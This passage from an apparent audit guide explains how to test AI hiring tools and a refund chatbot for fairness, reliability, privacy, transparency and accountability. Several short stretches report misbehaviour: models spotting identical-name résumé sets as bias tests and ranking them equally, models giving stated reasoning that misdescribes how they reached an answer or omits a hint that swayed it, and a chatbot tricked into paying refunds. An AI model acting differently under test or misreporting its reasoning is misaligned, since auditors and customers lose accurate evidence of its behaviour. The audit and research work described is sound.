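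| False-positive rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 20 ÷ 160 = 12.5% | 2 ÷ 52 = 3.8% | Unqualified people have the same chance in both groups |
| Precision | Qualified people selected ÷ all people selected | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% | 36 ÷ 38 = 94.7% | Being selected is equally good evidence of being qualified |

People have reasons to prefer different measures. A qualified applicant who didn't get an interview will care about the true-positive rate. A manager who relies on the tool's choices will care about precision. Someone who thinks the job description itself keeps people out will look at selection rates, because the other measures depend on the job description's definition of "qualified".

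Calibration applies to tools that give each applicant a score. A tool is calibrated across groups if, for every score *s*:

P(qualified | score = *s*, group A) = P(qualified | score = *s*, group B)

A stricter version also requires the score to match the probability, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. A manager can then read a score of 0.7 the same way for everyone. An auditor needs the individual scores to check this, which the counts in the table don't include.

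### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for the impact ratio, 0.8, comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer had not intended to discriminate.

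In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies adopted guidelines on selection procedures, which appear in the federal regulations. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb for enforcement, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers.

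A ratio below 0.8 starts an inquiry. The employer can defend its procedure by showing that it is job-related, and a challenger can respond by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact. An auditor can examine the same two issues in the same order. For example, if the hiring tool rejects people with employment gaps, the auditor can ask whether those gaps predict poor work, and how the ratio changes if the tool ignores them.

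The rule's legal future is uncertain. A 2026 opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to them from federal hiring rules. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final repeal of its own guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders reply that Supreme Court decisions have long allowed claims based on unequal effects.

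Auditors can keep using the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines. New York City's bias-audit law relies on it, and customers can put it in their contracts. The 0.8 threshold is only a convention, so a customer can require 0.9 instead.

### A near miss

The hiring tool's ratio of 0.76 is below 0.8, but it comes from only 100 applicants in group B. An auditor can calculate an approximate 95% interval from the logarithm of the ratio:

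ln(0.76) ± 1.96 × √(1/38 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/400)

This gives a range of about 0.58 to 0.99. The range excludes 1, so there is some evidence that the tool really selects the two groups at different rates. But it includes the pass mark of 0.8, so the auditor can't be confident whether the tool would pass if tested on more applicants. If the tool had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, and the tool would have passed.

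The audit criterion therefore has to specify how to treat uncertainty. If it compares only the ratio with 0.8, the tool fails. If a tool fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, this tool passes, but so would almost any tool with few applicants from group B. If the whole interval must be above 0.8, this tool fails, but so would many fair tools with small samples. A sensible compromise is to base the finding on the ratio and publish the interval beside it.

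### Passing on a different measure

The true-positive rate is 75% in both groups, so the tool meets the criterion that qualified people in each group should have the same chance of an interview. The selection rates differ because the recruiters considered 60% of group A qualified but 48% of group B (the groups' base rates).

This pass is uncertain too. The true-positive rates are equal in the sample, but there could still be a real gap between the groups. Group B has only 48 qualified people, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points in favour of one group to 13 in favour of the other.

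The pass also depends on the recruiters' judgments of who is qualified. If they overlooked 12 qualified people in group B, all of whom the tool rejected, the true-positive rate for that group would be 36 out of 60, or 60%. A test can miss discrimination completely if the recruiters have the same biases as the tool. The employer's records of job performance would not solve this, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor can have a second pair of recruiters judge a sample of the applications, with names and other clues to group membership removed, and compare their judgments with the original ones.

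The impact ratio does not rely on anyone's judgement of who is qualified, which is a good reason to calculate it first. But a tool that chose people at random would do well on it. The auditor should report both that this tool did not meet the criterion on selection rates and that it met the one on true-positive rates, though with wide uncertainty.

### Why a tool can't pass on every measure

A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, made this problem widely known. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims.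 She also showed that they were connected, through this equation:

False-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true-positive rate

Here *p* is the base rate. In the COMPAS data it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision for both, their false-positive and true-positive rates cannot both be equal.

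Suppose, for example, that the hiring tool selects two more people from group B, both unqualified. The impact ratio rises to 0.80, precision is now 90% in both groups, and the true-positive rate is still 75% in both. But the false-positive rate is 12.5% in group A and 7.7% in group B. To equalise the false-positive rates, the tool would have to select two or three more unqualified people from group B, which would lower its precision there to about 85%. The selection rates would still differ, at 50% in group A and about 42.5% in group B.

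In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in the stricter sense, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

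This follows from a little algebra. Let *x* be the average score of unqualified people and *y* that of qualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. If *y* is less than 1, then *x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups because they share *x* and *y*, but the right side is 1.5 for group A and about 0.92 for group B. So *y* must be 1, and the first equation then gives *x* = 0, which means every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

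### What the proofs settle

These results apply to human recruiters as much as to software. When base rates differ, a supplier cannot meet every definition of fairness, and an auditor can always find some measure on which an imperfect product looks unfair. If a standard requires a product to be "free of bias" without naming a measure, whoever chooses the measure can determine the finding.

The proofs don't establish which measure is right. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The proofs also don't rule out auditing fairness, because an auditor can check each measure by itself and some pairs are compatible. For example, the altered hiring tool had equal precision and equal true-positive rates.

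The impossibility result also doesn't excuse large gaps between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions if the groups' base rates are close or its predictions are nearly perfect. If a supplier cites the result to defend a 30-point gap in true-positive rates, the auditor should ask what the supplier gained on another measure in return, because a poor tool can be worse than necessary on every measure.

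Finally, the equations take base rates as given. If group B has a lower base rate because the job description asks for a degree that the work doesn't require, the employer can drop that requirement, which may help applicants more than any adjustment to the tool.

### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can look fair to each group and still treat a combination of groups badly. For example, it might select 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women from ethnic group A, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women from ethnic group B. The selection rate is 50% for both ethnic groups and both sexes, but the tool selects men in group B at only two-thirds the rate of men in group A. Microsoft's goal F1 includes such combinations, but an employer that calculates ratios only by sex and by ethnic group would miss the difference.

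Evidence suggests that combinations of characteristics matter in practice. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten openly available language models on job applications that signalled race, gender and age. The share of applicants whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations, mainly because of differences by age. Rejection by every model is much worse for an applicant than rejection by one, because it could mean rejection by every employer that uses such a model. An audit of a single product can't detect whether other models would reject the same applicants.

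Each extra characteristic makes the groups smaller. If a tool selects half of all applicants at random, and two groups have 20 applicants each, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With groups of 400 and 100, that happens about 5% of the time. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair tool has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

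The auditor should name the most important combinations in advance, correct for the number of comparisons and set a minimum group size. If a group is smaller than that, the auditor can combine several months of data, or add results from other employers that use the same tool in the same way. If the group is still too small, the auditor should report the finding as "undetermined". The auditor can then read that group's rejected applications one by one, which may reveal a fault that statistics can't.

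### When nobody has recorded people's groups

Many employers don't know which groups their applicants belong to, and some applicants prefer not to say. Even a few blank answers can change the impact ratio considerably. Suppose another 20 people apply for the interviews without stating their group, and the tool selects 10 of them. Depending on which groups they belong to, the ratio could be between 0.67 and 0.89. An auditor should publish that range instead of quietly leaving those people out.

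Some auditors estimate people's demographic groups from their names or addresses. Random mistakes in these estimates mix the groups together, which tends to make a real gap look smaller. The estimates can also be wrong more often for some people, such as women who have taken a husband's surname. A voluntary survey, like the one suggested for the bank's loan applicants, is usually better evidence if enough people answer it.

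The American guidelines give employers a reason to keep records. If an employer has no data on adverse impact and employs unusually few people from a group, agencies may infer that its selection process is at fault. A private standard could adopt the milder rule that missing data never counts as a pass. American employers may soon have less of this data, because EEOC (2026) has proposed to stop requiring them to file demographic reports.

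Hiring products still need to be tested for fairness when names are deleted from applications. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine openly available models could infer demographic identity from the text of résumés without names. But *Beyond the Name* (2026) cautions that a model's ability to infer someone's background does not prove that the background affects a hiring decision.

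### Paired tests of language models

An auditor can test the tool without real applicants' data by sending it two copies of an invented application that differ only in the name. Economists have long used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used it to test 14 language models on 24,024 pairs each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, made different decisions on the two copies in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the name associated with white people in 953 of these and the name associated with Black people in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Every later model showed either no significant gap or an advantage for names associated with Black people, of up to 3.01 points.

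In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They combined 12 résumés with 40 names signalling sex and one of four racial groups, and did the same with 12 loan files and 12 emergency medical cases. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four. The researchers made 40,726 requests in total.

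None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models shortlisted 56% of the hiring applications. The shortlisting rates for applications with Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. Applications with Black names had slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale.

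A finding of no bias is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect bias. To check this ability, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the rankings. They recovered large disparities well, measuring 0.48 standard deviations where they had added 0.50, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. The test could therefore have missed a small bias in at least some of the rankings.

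Their study also shows how an audit can create a bias that isn't in the model. One rewording of the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points because those names had ended up on weaker résumés, and the difference vanished once the researchers corrected for this. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. Auditors should put every name on every résumé and vary the order of the applicants.

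When four applications were identical except for the names, the models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias, and they always ranked all four equally. They rarely described it that way when the applications also differed in quality. An auditor is therefore likely to learn more from applications that resemble the ones the product normally handles.

Tools that rank people need more than one fairness measure. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) describes a test with 100 invented candidates and ten demographic changes. Gaps in true- and false-positive rates were acceptable for every change, but measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave some borderline results. One of these came from the neutral baseline, so auditors should measure a tool's ordinary variation before attributing a shift to bias.

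Paired tests can't replace the impact ratio. The hiring tool could treat identical applications identically and still select 50% of group A and 38% of group B, because the groups' real applications differ. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which used altered CVs to audit recruitment software, makes the same distinction and does not certify any model as fair. An auditor with access to real applications should use both.

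### Products that generate text or images

A chatbot that gives career advice or a program that draws pictures doesn't select people, so it has no selection rate. The auditor has to find something in its output to measure instead.

One method is to ask for an answer that contains a number. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, presenting the candidate as a man and as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same experience and qualifications. Five models, including older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in every test, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Recommendations for the female versions used more words about warmth and fewer about taking charge.

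The male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The difference in the recommendations largely followed those words. In a smaller test with the same descriptions in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as a senior expert. An auditor who wants to know whether gender itself matters should first change only the name and pronouns and leave every other word unchanged.

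Another method is to count who appears in the output. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a test that asked models to invent names for people in various occupations. The models rarely gave female names to orthopaedic surgeons but mostly gave them to obstetricians and gynaecologists. But when the same models matched applicants against a clear job description, they showed little or no bias between subgroups on average. A model can produce stereotypes and still select people fairly, so the auditor should test the task the product performs.

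For an image generator, the auditor could request 200 pictures of "a surgeon at work" and have several people record whether each surgeon appears to be a man or a woman. If 60 appear to be women, the share is 30%, with an interval of about 24% to 37%. Whether that is fair depends on whether it is compared with the share of women among surgeons today, among medical students, or in the whole population. The standard has to specify which comparison to use, and the right one may differ between a history textbook and a recruitment poster. The auditor should also test prompts that specify a woman, because a product that doesn't show one when asked is faulty under any comparison.

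For longer text, reviewers who can't see users' names can compare the product's answers to the same question from users with different names. They could record, for example, whether each answer recommends negotiating a salary or suggests a less senior job. The auditor can then compare how often each occurs between groups, even though the product never makes a decision.

### What a standard has to specify

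Someone has to make each of these choices before an auditor can check whether a product is fair. The table shows one set for the hiring tool.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | A and B, men and women, and the four combinations |
| Decision and period | The tool's choice of whom to interview, over 12 months |
| Who counts as qualified | Anyone whom two recruiters approve without seeing the tool's choice |
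| Measure and reason | True-positive rate, because the employer wants qualified people to have an equal chance |
| Pass mark | A difference of no more than 10 points, including the whole 95% interval |
| Second measure | An impact ratio below 0.80 leads to a review of the job requirements |
| Small groups and missing data | "Undetermined" if the interval extends beyond the limit on either side, and a published range for blank answers |

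A general standard can't sensibly set all of these for every product, but it can require the company to set and publish them before the test. It should also require the company to explain its choice of measure to the people affected. Otherwise, an employer could calculate all five measures and publish only the one with the best result.

With six months of applications, the comparison of groups A and B in the example would be undetermined, because the interval of 13 points either way is too wide for a 10-point limit. If the next six months produced the same numbers, the interval would narrow to about 9.5 points either way, and that comparison would pass. The impact ratio would still be 0.76, so the employer would also have to review whether all of its requirements are necessary for the job.

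## Testing reliability, privacy, transparency and accountability

Suppose the retailer now lets its chatbot approve or refuse refunds of up to €200 by itself, and the supplier has trained the model further on 50,000 old customer conversations. A wrong answer can cost a customer money, and the model may have memorised what some customers wrote.

Reliability criteria are mostly outcome criteria, while those for privacy, transparency and accountability are mostly process criteria. To test privacy and transparency, an auditor can also measure whether the model leaks personal data and whether people understand what the company tells them.

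### Reliability under stated conditions

| Audit criterion | Evidence | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| In normal use, fewer than 1% of refund decisions contradict the written policy, at 95% confidence | Two people's marks for decisions on randomly drawn customer requests | 800 test requests that reword the same 40 cases |
| The same limit holds for requests with photos and for requests in Polish | A separate random sample of each | A good average that hides a bad result for one of them |
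| The chatbot makes no refund decisions when it can't reach the order records | A trial in which the tester cuts the connection | A test of the model without the order system |

Owotogbe and colleagues define robustness as a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Evidence about one kind of change doesn't apply to another, so a chatbot that copes with spelling mistakes may still misread a blurred photo of a receipt. Before testing, the auditor should list the conditions to be covered, such as languages, photos and the busiest week of the year, because the finding will apply only to those conditions.

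An error rate suits natural disturbances such as blurred photos. It is much less useful for deliberate attacks, because a customer who finds a message that tricks a chatbot into paying a refund can reuse it and share it. A better criterion for attacks is a limit that holds whatever the model does. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems that has not yet been validated, gives the example of a server check that rejects refunds over a set limit. An auditor can test such a check by sending the payment system a request that exceeds the limit, for example one for €5,000.

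The table's third criterion covers parts of the product that the supplier doesn't control. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement about such parts only after practitioners commented on their list, so a team working from older literature could easily leave it out.

### How many tests are enough

A test without errors doesn't prove that a product makes none. If the chatbot's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

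0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

299 tests without an error support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 1%. For other limits, the number of error-free tests needed is about 3 divided by the limit, such as 3,000 tests for a limit of 0.1%.

If the chatbot makes some errors, the auditor needs more tests. There must be enough that a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would make that many errors or fewer at most 5% of the time.

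| Errors found | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 |
| 1 | About 475 |
| 2 | About 630 |
| 3 | About 775 |

This is stricter than the retailer's first criterion, which allowed up to 10 wrong answers on 500 questions, or 2%. To show with 95% confidence that its true error rate was below 2%, a chatbot could have made at most 4 errors. Either rule can be reasonable if the parties know which one they have agreed to.

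A small test can also fail a good product. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without an error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which also considers a true rate at half the limit, recommends setting in advance both the risk of passing a bad product and the risk of failing a good one. With about 1,950 tests and up to 12 errors allowed, this chatbot would pass about 80% of the time, while one with a 1% error rate would pass no more than 5% of the time.

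The parties must fix the number of tests and the confidence level before testing begins. A supplier that runs 300 tests, finds one error and keeps adding tests until the results meet the target has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad product. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory pointed out that a tester can report the same results at any confidence level. Five tests without a failure support a failure rate below 45% at 95% confidence, or below 13% at 50% confidence, so a supplier that chooses the level after testing can quote the lower figure.

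All of this assumes the tests are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that counting several pages of one bank statement, or several invoices from one supplier's template, as independent tests can make a result look much more certain than it is. Counting 800 refund requests as independent tests when they only reword 40 cases can have the same effect. An auditor who draws requests from the retailer's records should take no more than one from each customer.

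The minimum number of tests applies to each operating condition separately. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes this point about laser sensors that detect objects around a car. For the chatbot, text requests in English, requests with photos and requests in Polish would each need at least 300 tests. If the retailer gets only 50 requests a year in Polish, the auditor can't support a 1% limit for them. The retailer could accept a looser limit or send those requests to a person.

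If a product gets 1% of its decisions wrong and the people marking those decisions also get 1% wrong, their mistakes are as common as the errors they are looking for. Two people should therefore mark each decision separately and settle disagreements by checking the written policy.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A supplier may instead offer a benchmark score, a model's result on a published set of questions. It can help a buyer choose between models, but it can't show that the chatbot meets a 1% limit, because the questions aren't a random sample of the retailer's requests and the model answers them without the retailer's instructions, policy file or payment system. Srivastava observes that a model with a good benchmark score may still be used with an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality, or a monitor that nobody is responsible for.

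The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

Safety benchmarks are also too small to find rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would still get a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, 73% of the time. Even 520 requests without a harmful answer support only the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, which would allow up to 57 harmful answers a month in a product with 10,000 monthly conversations. The real figure could be much lower, since few customers send requests like those in the test, or higher if customers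 find tricks that the test left out.

### Privacy

| Audit criterion | Evidence | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot receives only personal data that has a legal basis and that it needs for refunds | A comparison of the data inventory with the data the system actually sends, and a trial without each item | A privacy policy that nobody has compared with the system |
| No customer's messages remain after 90 days, unless an appeal is open | A search for an invented customer in every place that holds data | Deletion from the main database only |
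| At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a membership test identifies no more than 0.5% of the training conversations | A test on 10,000 conversations from the training data and 10,000 others | A low average score |

EU data-protection law requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to use only the data their purpose requires, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The legal basis needs checking for the 50,000 old conversations, because people who wrote in about a broken lamp may not have expected the supplier to train a model on their messages. The auditor should read the notice these people saw at the time and ask the company's lawyer to explain in writing why the new use is lawful.

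An auditor can more easily test whether the chatbot needs the personal data it receives. Suppose the retailer sends it each customer's date of birth. The auditor can rerun the reliability test without the dates, and if the chatbot's errors don't increase, the retailer can stop sending them.

To test deletion, the auditor invents a customer with an unusual name, has a few conversations with the chatbot as that customer, and waits until the 90 days are over. The auditor then searches for the name in the database, the logs, the backups and the supplier's own systems. Suppliers often keep copies to look for faults, and the retailer may not know these copies exist.

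### Testing for leaks of training data

A chatbot that can look up orders may show a customer another customer's order. This is the most obvious kind of leak, and it doesn't involve training. To test for it, the auditor should open two test accounts and, while logged in to one, try to get the address stored in the other.

A model can repeat what it memorised in training. To test for this, the supplier can add invented messages containing made-up phone numbers to the training data. After training, the auditor gives the model the start of each message. If the model completes the phone number, it has memorised it.

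Membership inference tests whether someone can work out that a particular record was in the training data. It works because models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. Revealing that a record was in the training data can be harmful even if the model never repeats it. For example, if a model was trained only on messages from customers with unpaid debts, confirming that a customer's message was included reveals that the customer had unpaid debts.

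Suppose the supplier picks 10,000 conversations at random and keeps them out of training. The tester mixes them with 10,000 conversations from the training data and flags those that the model predicts unusually well. If the tester flags 10 of the first group (0.1%) and 300 of the second (3%), nearly all the flags are correct, and the model has exposed about 300 conversations. Yet the tester's overall accuracy is only 51.5%, when guessing would give 50%. A supplier could truthfully report that figure as evidence that the model leaks almost nothing. The criterion therefore limits the share of training conversations that the tester can identify at a low false-alarm rate.

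The supplier has to choose the 10,000 conversations at random. If it used last month's conversations instead, the tester might only be distinguishing new messages from old ones.

A membership test can find a leak, but a cleverer tester might find one that the first tester missed. Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead. During training, the supplier limits how much the model can learn from any one record and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost as likely without that record. Formally, for any possible set of results:

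P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

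The formula also limits any membership test. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and an ε of 1, no tester can flag more than about 0.27% of the training conversations, so the chatbot would meet the criterion. At an ε of 8, the limit rises to practically all of them. The real leak might still be small, but the guarantee would have no practical value. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept "we use differential privacy" without the value of ε.

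The auditor also needs to know what counts as a record. If ε is 1 for each conversation, the guarantee for a customer with 20 conversations is only ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful. The supplier should therefore calculate ε for each customer. Adding more noise usually makes the model less accurate, so the auditor should repeat the reliability test on the model trained with noise.

A product's records may not include the privacy parameters ε and δ. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 public software projects that used responsible-AI tools or discussed responsible AI. Privacy tools accounted for 89.3% of the calls to responsible-AI tools, compared with 2.1% for fairness tools, but developers did not routinely log ε or δ. An auditor should therefore ask for these values before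 training starts, because calculating them afterwards requires the exact training settings.

### Transparency for three kinds of reader

| Audit criterion | Evidence | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's managers can find out from the supplier's documents what the chatbot may decide and where it fails | Managers' answers to questions about real situations | A complete document that only engineers can follow |
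| Customers know that a machine decides and how to reach a person | A short survey straight after the chat | A notice in the terms and conditions |
| The reason for a refusal is the one that actually decided it | Repeat requests with one fact changed | A fluent explanation that staff find convincing |

The retailer, its customers and a customer whose refund the chatbot has refused need different information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. It found that 28% of the users thought current transparency practices fit their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The researchers recruited many of the policy group through their own contacts, so these figures aren't precise worldwide estimates. But the gap is consistent with their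 explanation that builders have more say in what companies disclose.

An auditor can test a document by giving it to its intended users. Suppose 20 of the retailer's managers read the supplier's instructions and answer ten questions with the document in front of them. One question might be, "A customer sends a photo of a cracked lamp that cost €230. May the chatbot decide alone?" Another 20 managers answer the same questions without the document. If the second group does equally well, the questions test common sense, and the auditor learns little about the document.

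Suppose 18 of the 20 readers get the question about the lamp right. The 95% interval for the share of all managers who would get it right runs from about 68% to 99%. A trial of this size will expose a bad document, but it can't establish that a good one works for 95% of readers. The wrong answers are often the most useful result, because they can show which sentence needs rewriting. Asking people whether they understood gives much weaker evidence, since someone who has misread the limit as €250 will still say yes.

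To test the notice, the auditor can ask 100 customers at the end of a chat who they think decided their refund and how they would get a person to review it. The notice that the EU AI Act requires isn't enough for this, because a customer can know that the chatbot is a machine and still not realise that it makes the final decision on the refund.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders have scored the documents that model developers publish. The best-known effort, an index by Wan and colleagues, gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. The index's latest edition appeared in December 2025.

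| Group | Companies, with some individual scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon (39), OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral (18), Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the index's researchers, reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and made several stricter. But companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report,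 down from 74% a year earlier. Microsoft was among those that declined.

The scoring seems fairly consistent. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

The index measures disclosure, not behaviour. IBM's score of 95 shows that the company discloses a great deal, including enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, but the score doesn't show how often IBM's model is wrong. A low score isn't evidence of bad conduct either. *Silent Updates* (2026) applies the same caution to its own scorecard of what companies disclose about changes to models after release. If the model behind the chatbot can change without notice, the retailer should require its supplier to announce every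 change and rerun the tests.

Scores also depend on the questions asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation the EU AI Act calls for. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Two small Meta models each scored 31 out of 42, or 74%, far above Meta's 31 out of 100 in the index, although the index covered a later model. It would be more useful for a buyer to read the answers relevant to its own product than to compare totals. For the chatbot, useful items in the index include how long the developer keeps data and whether it publishes a change log.

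### When a model explains its own answer

Customers will want to know why a chatbot refused their refund. The easiest way to give a reason is to have the chatbot write one, but that reason may be fluent and still be wrong about how the chatbot reached its decision.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, to add 36 and 59, and traced its internal calculations. The model combined a rough estimate, "something near 36 plus something near 60", with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right, but the explanation left out the estimate.

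Other researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 498 questions and 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most customers see.

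These percentages are rough. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 responses with three methods and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, and they still see written reasoning as useful for communication and monitoring. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions evidence that the reasoning tends to be accurate when a model needs to write it out to solve the task. A chatbot may not need to write anything down to reject a late return, so an auditor shouldn't count on its reasoning being accurate here.

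The auditor can test the reasons that a chatbot gives for its decisions. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be more consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factor that a model called decisive and see whether its answer changes. Suppose the chatbot refuses a refund because the customer asked after more than 30 days. The auditor sends the same request with a date 20 days after delivery. If the chatbot still refuses, either the reason was false or it left out another reason. The auditor should also change something that the chatbot didn't mention, such as the number of earlier complaints, to see whether that affects the decision.

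Testing a single request once isn't enough, because a model can answer the same request differently on different days. The auditor might take 100 refusals, send each version of the request five times, and set a limit on how many of the stated reasons may fail. A stated reason can still pass if the model used a shortcut that the auditor didn't think to vary. Barez and colleagues say that testers need access to the model's internals to detect some shortcuts.

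In a better design for refunds, the model extracts the facts from the customer's message and ordinary software applies the returns policy to them. The software would record which rule decided the case, and the customer could dispute the facts the model extracted.

### Accountability

| Audit criterion | Evidence | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| A named manager, or a deputy on duty, can stop automatic refunds within 10 minutes | A timed drill | A name on a form, and a switch that nobody has tried |
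| Staff can reconstruct any decision from the past 90 days within one working day | Reconstructions of decisions that the auditor picks | A log that records only that a chat took place |
| A person with power to overturn the decision answers every appeal within five working days | Traced complaints, and one made by the auditor | A form that sends the customer back to the chatbot |

Companies can produce a document for each of these criteria, so the auditor has to check whether the arrangements work. A good method is to follow one real complaint from start to finish. The auditor should choose it at random from all customer communications, including phone calls and letters, because the company would suggest one that it handled well.

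Suppose a customer ordered a lamp for €149 on 28 January and received it on 10 February. On 3 March she reported that it was broken, and the chatbot refused a refund because 30 days had passed. She complained on 5 March.

The auditor first tries to reconstruct what happened on 3 March from the log. It should contain the customer's message, the order data and policy text that the chatbot retrieved, the versions of the model and its instructions, the reply, and any action in the payment system. In this case, the log shows that the chatbot counted 34 days from the order. Under the written policy, the period starts at delivery, which was only 21 days earlier, so the customer should have received her refund.

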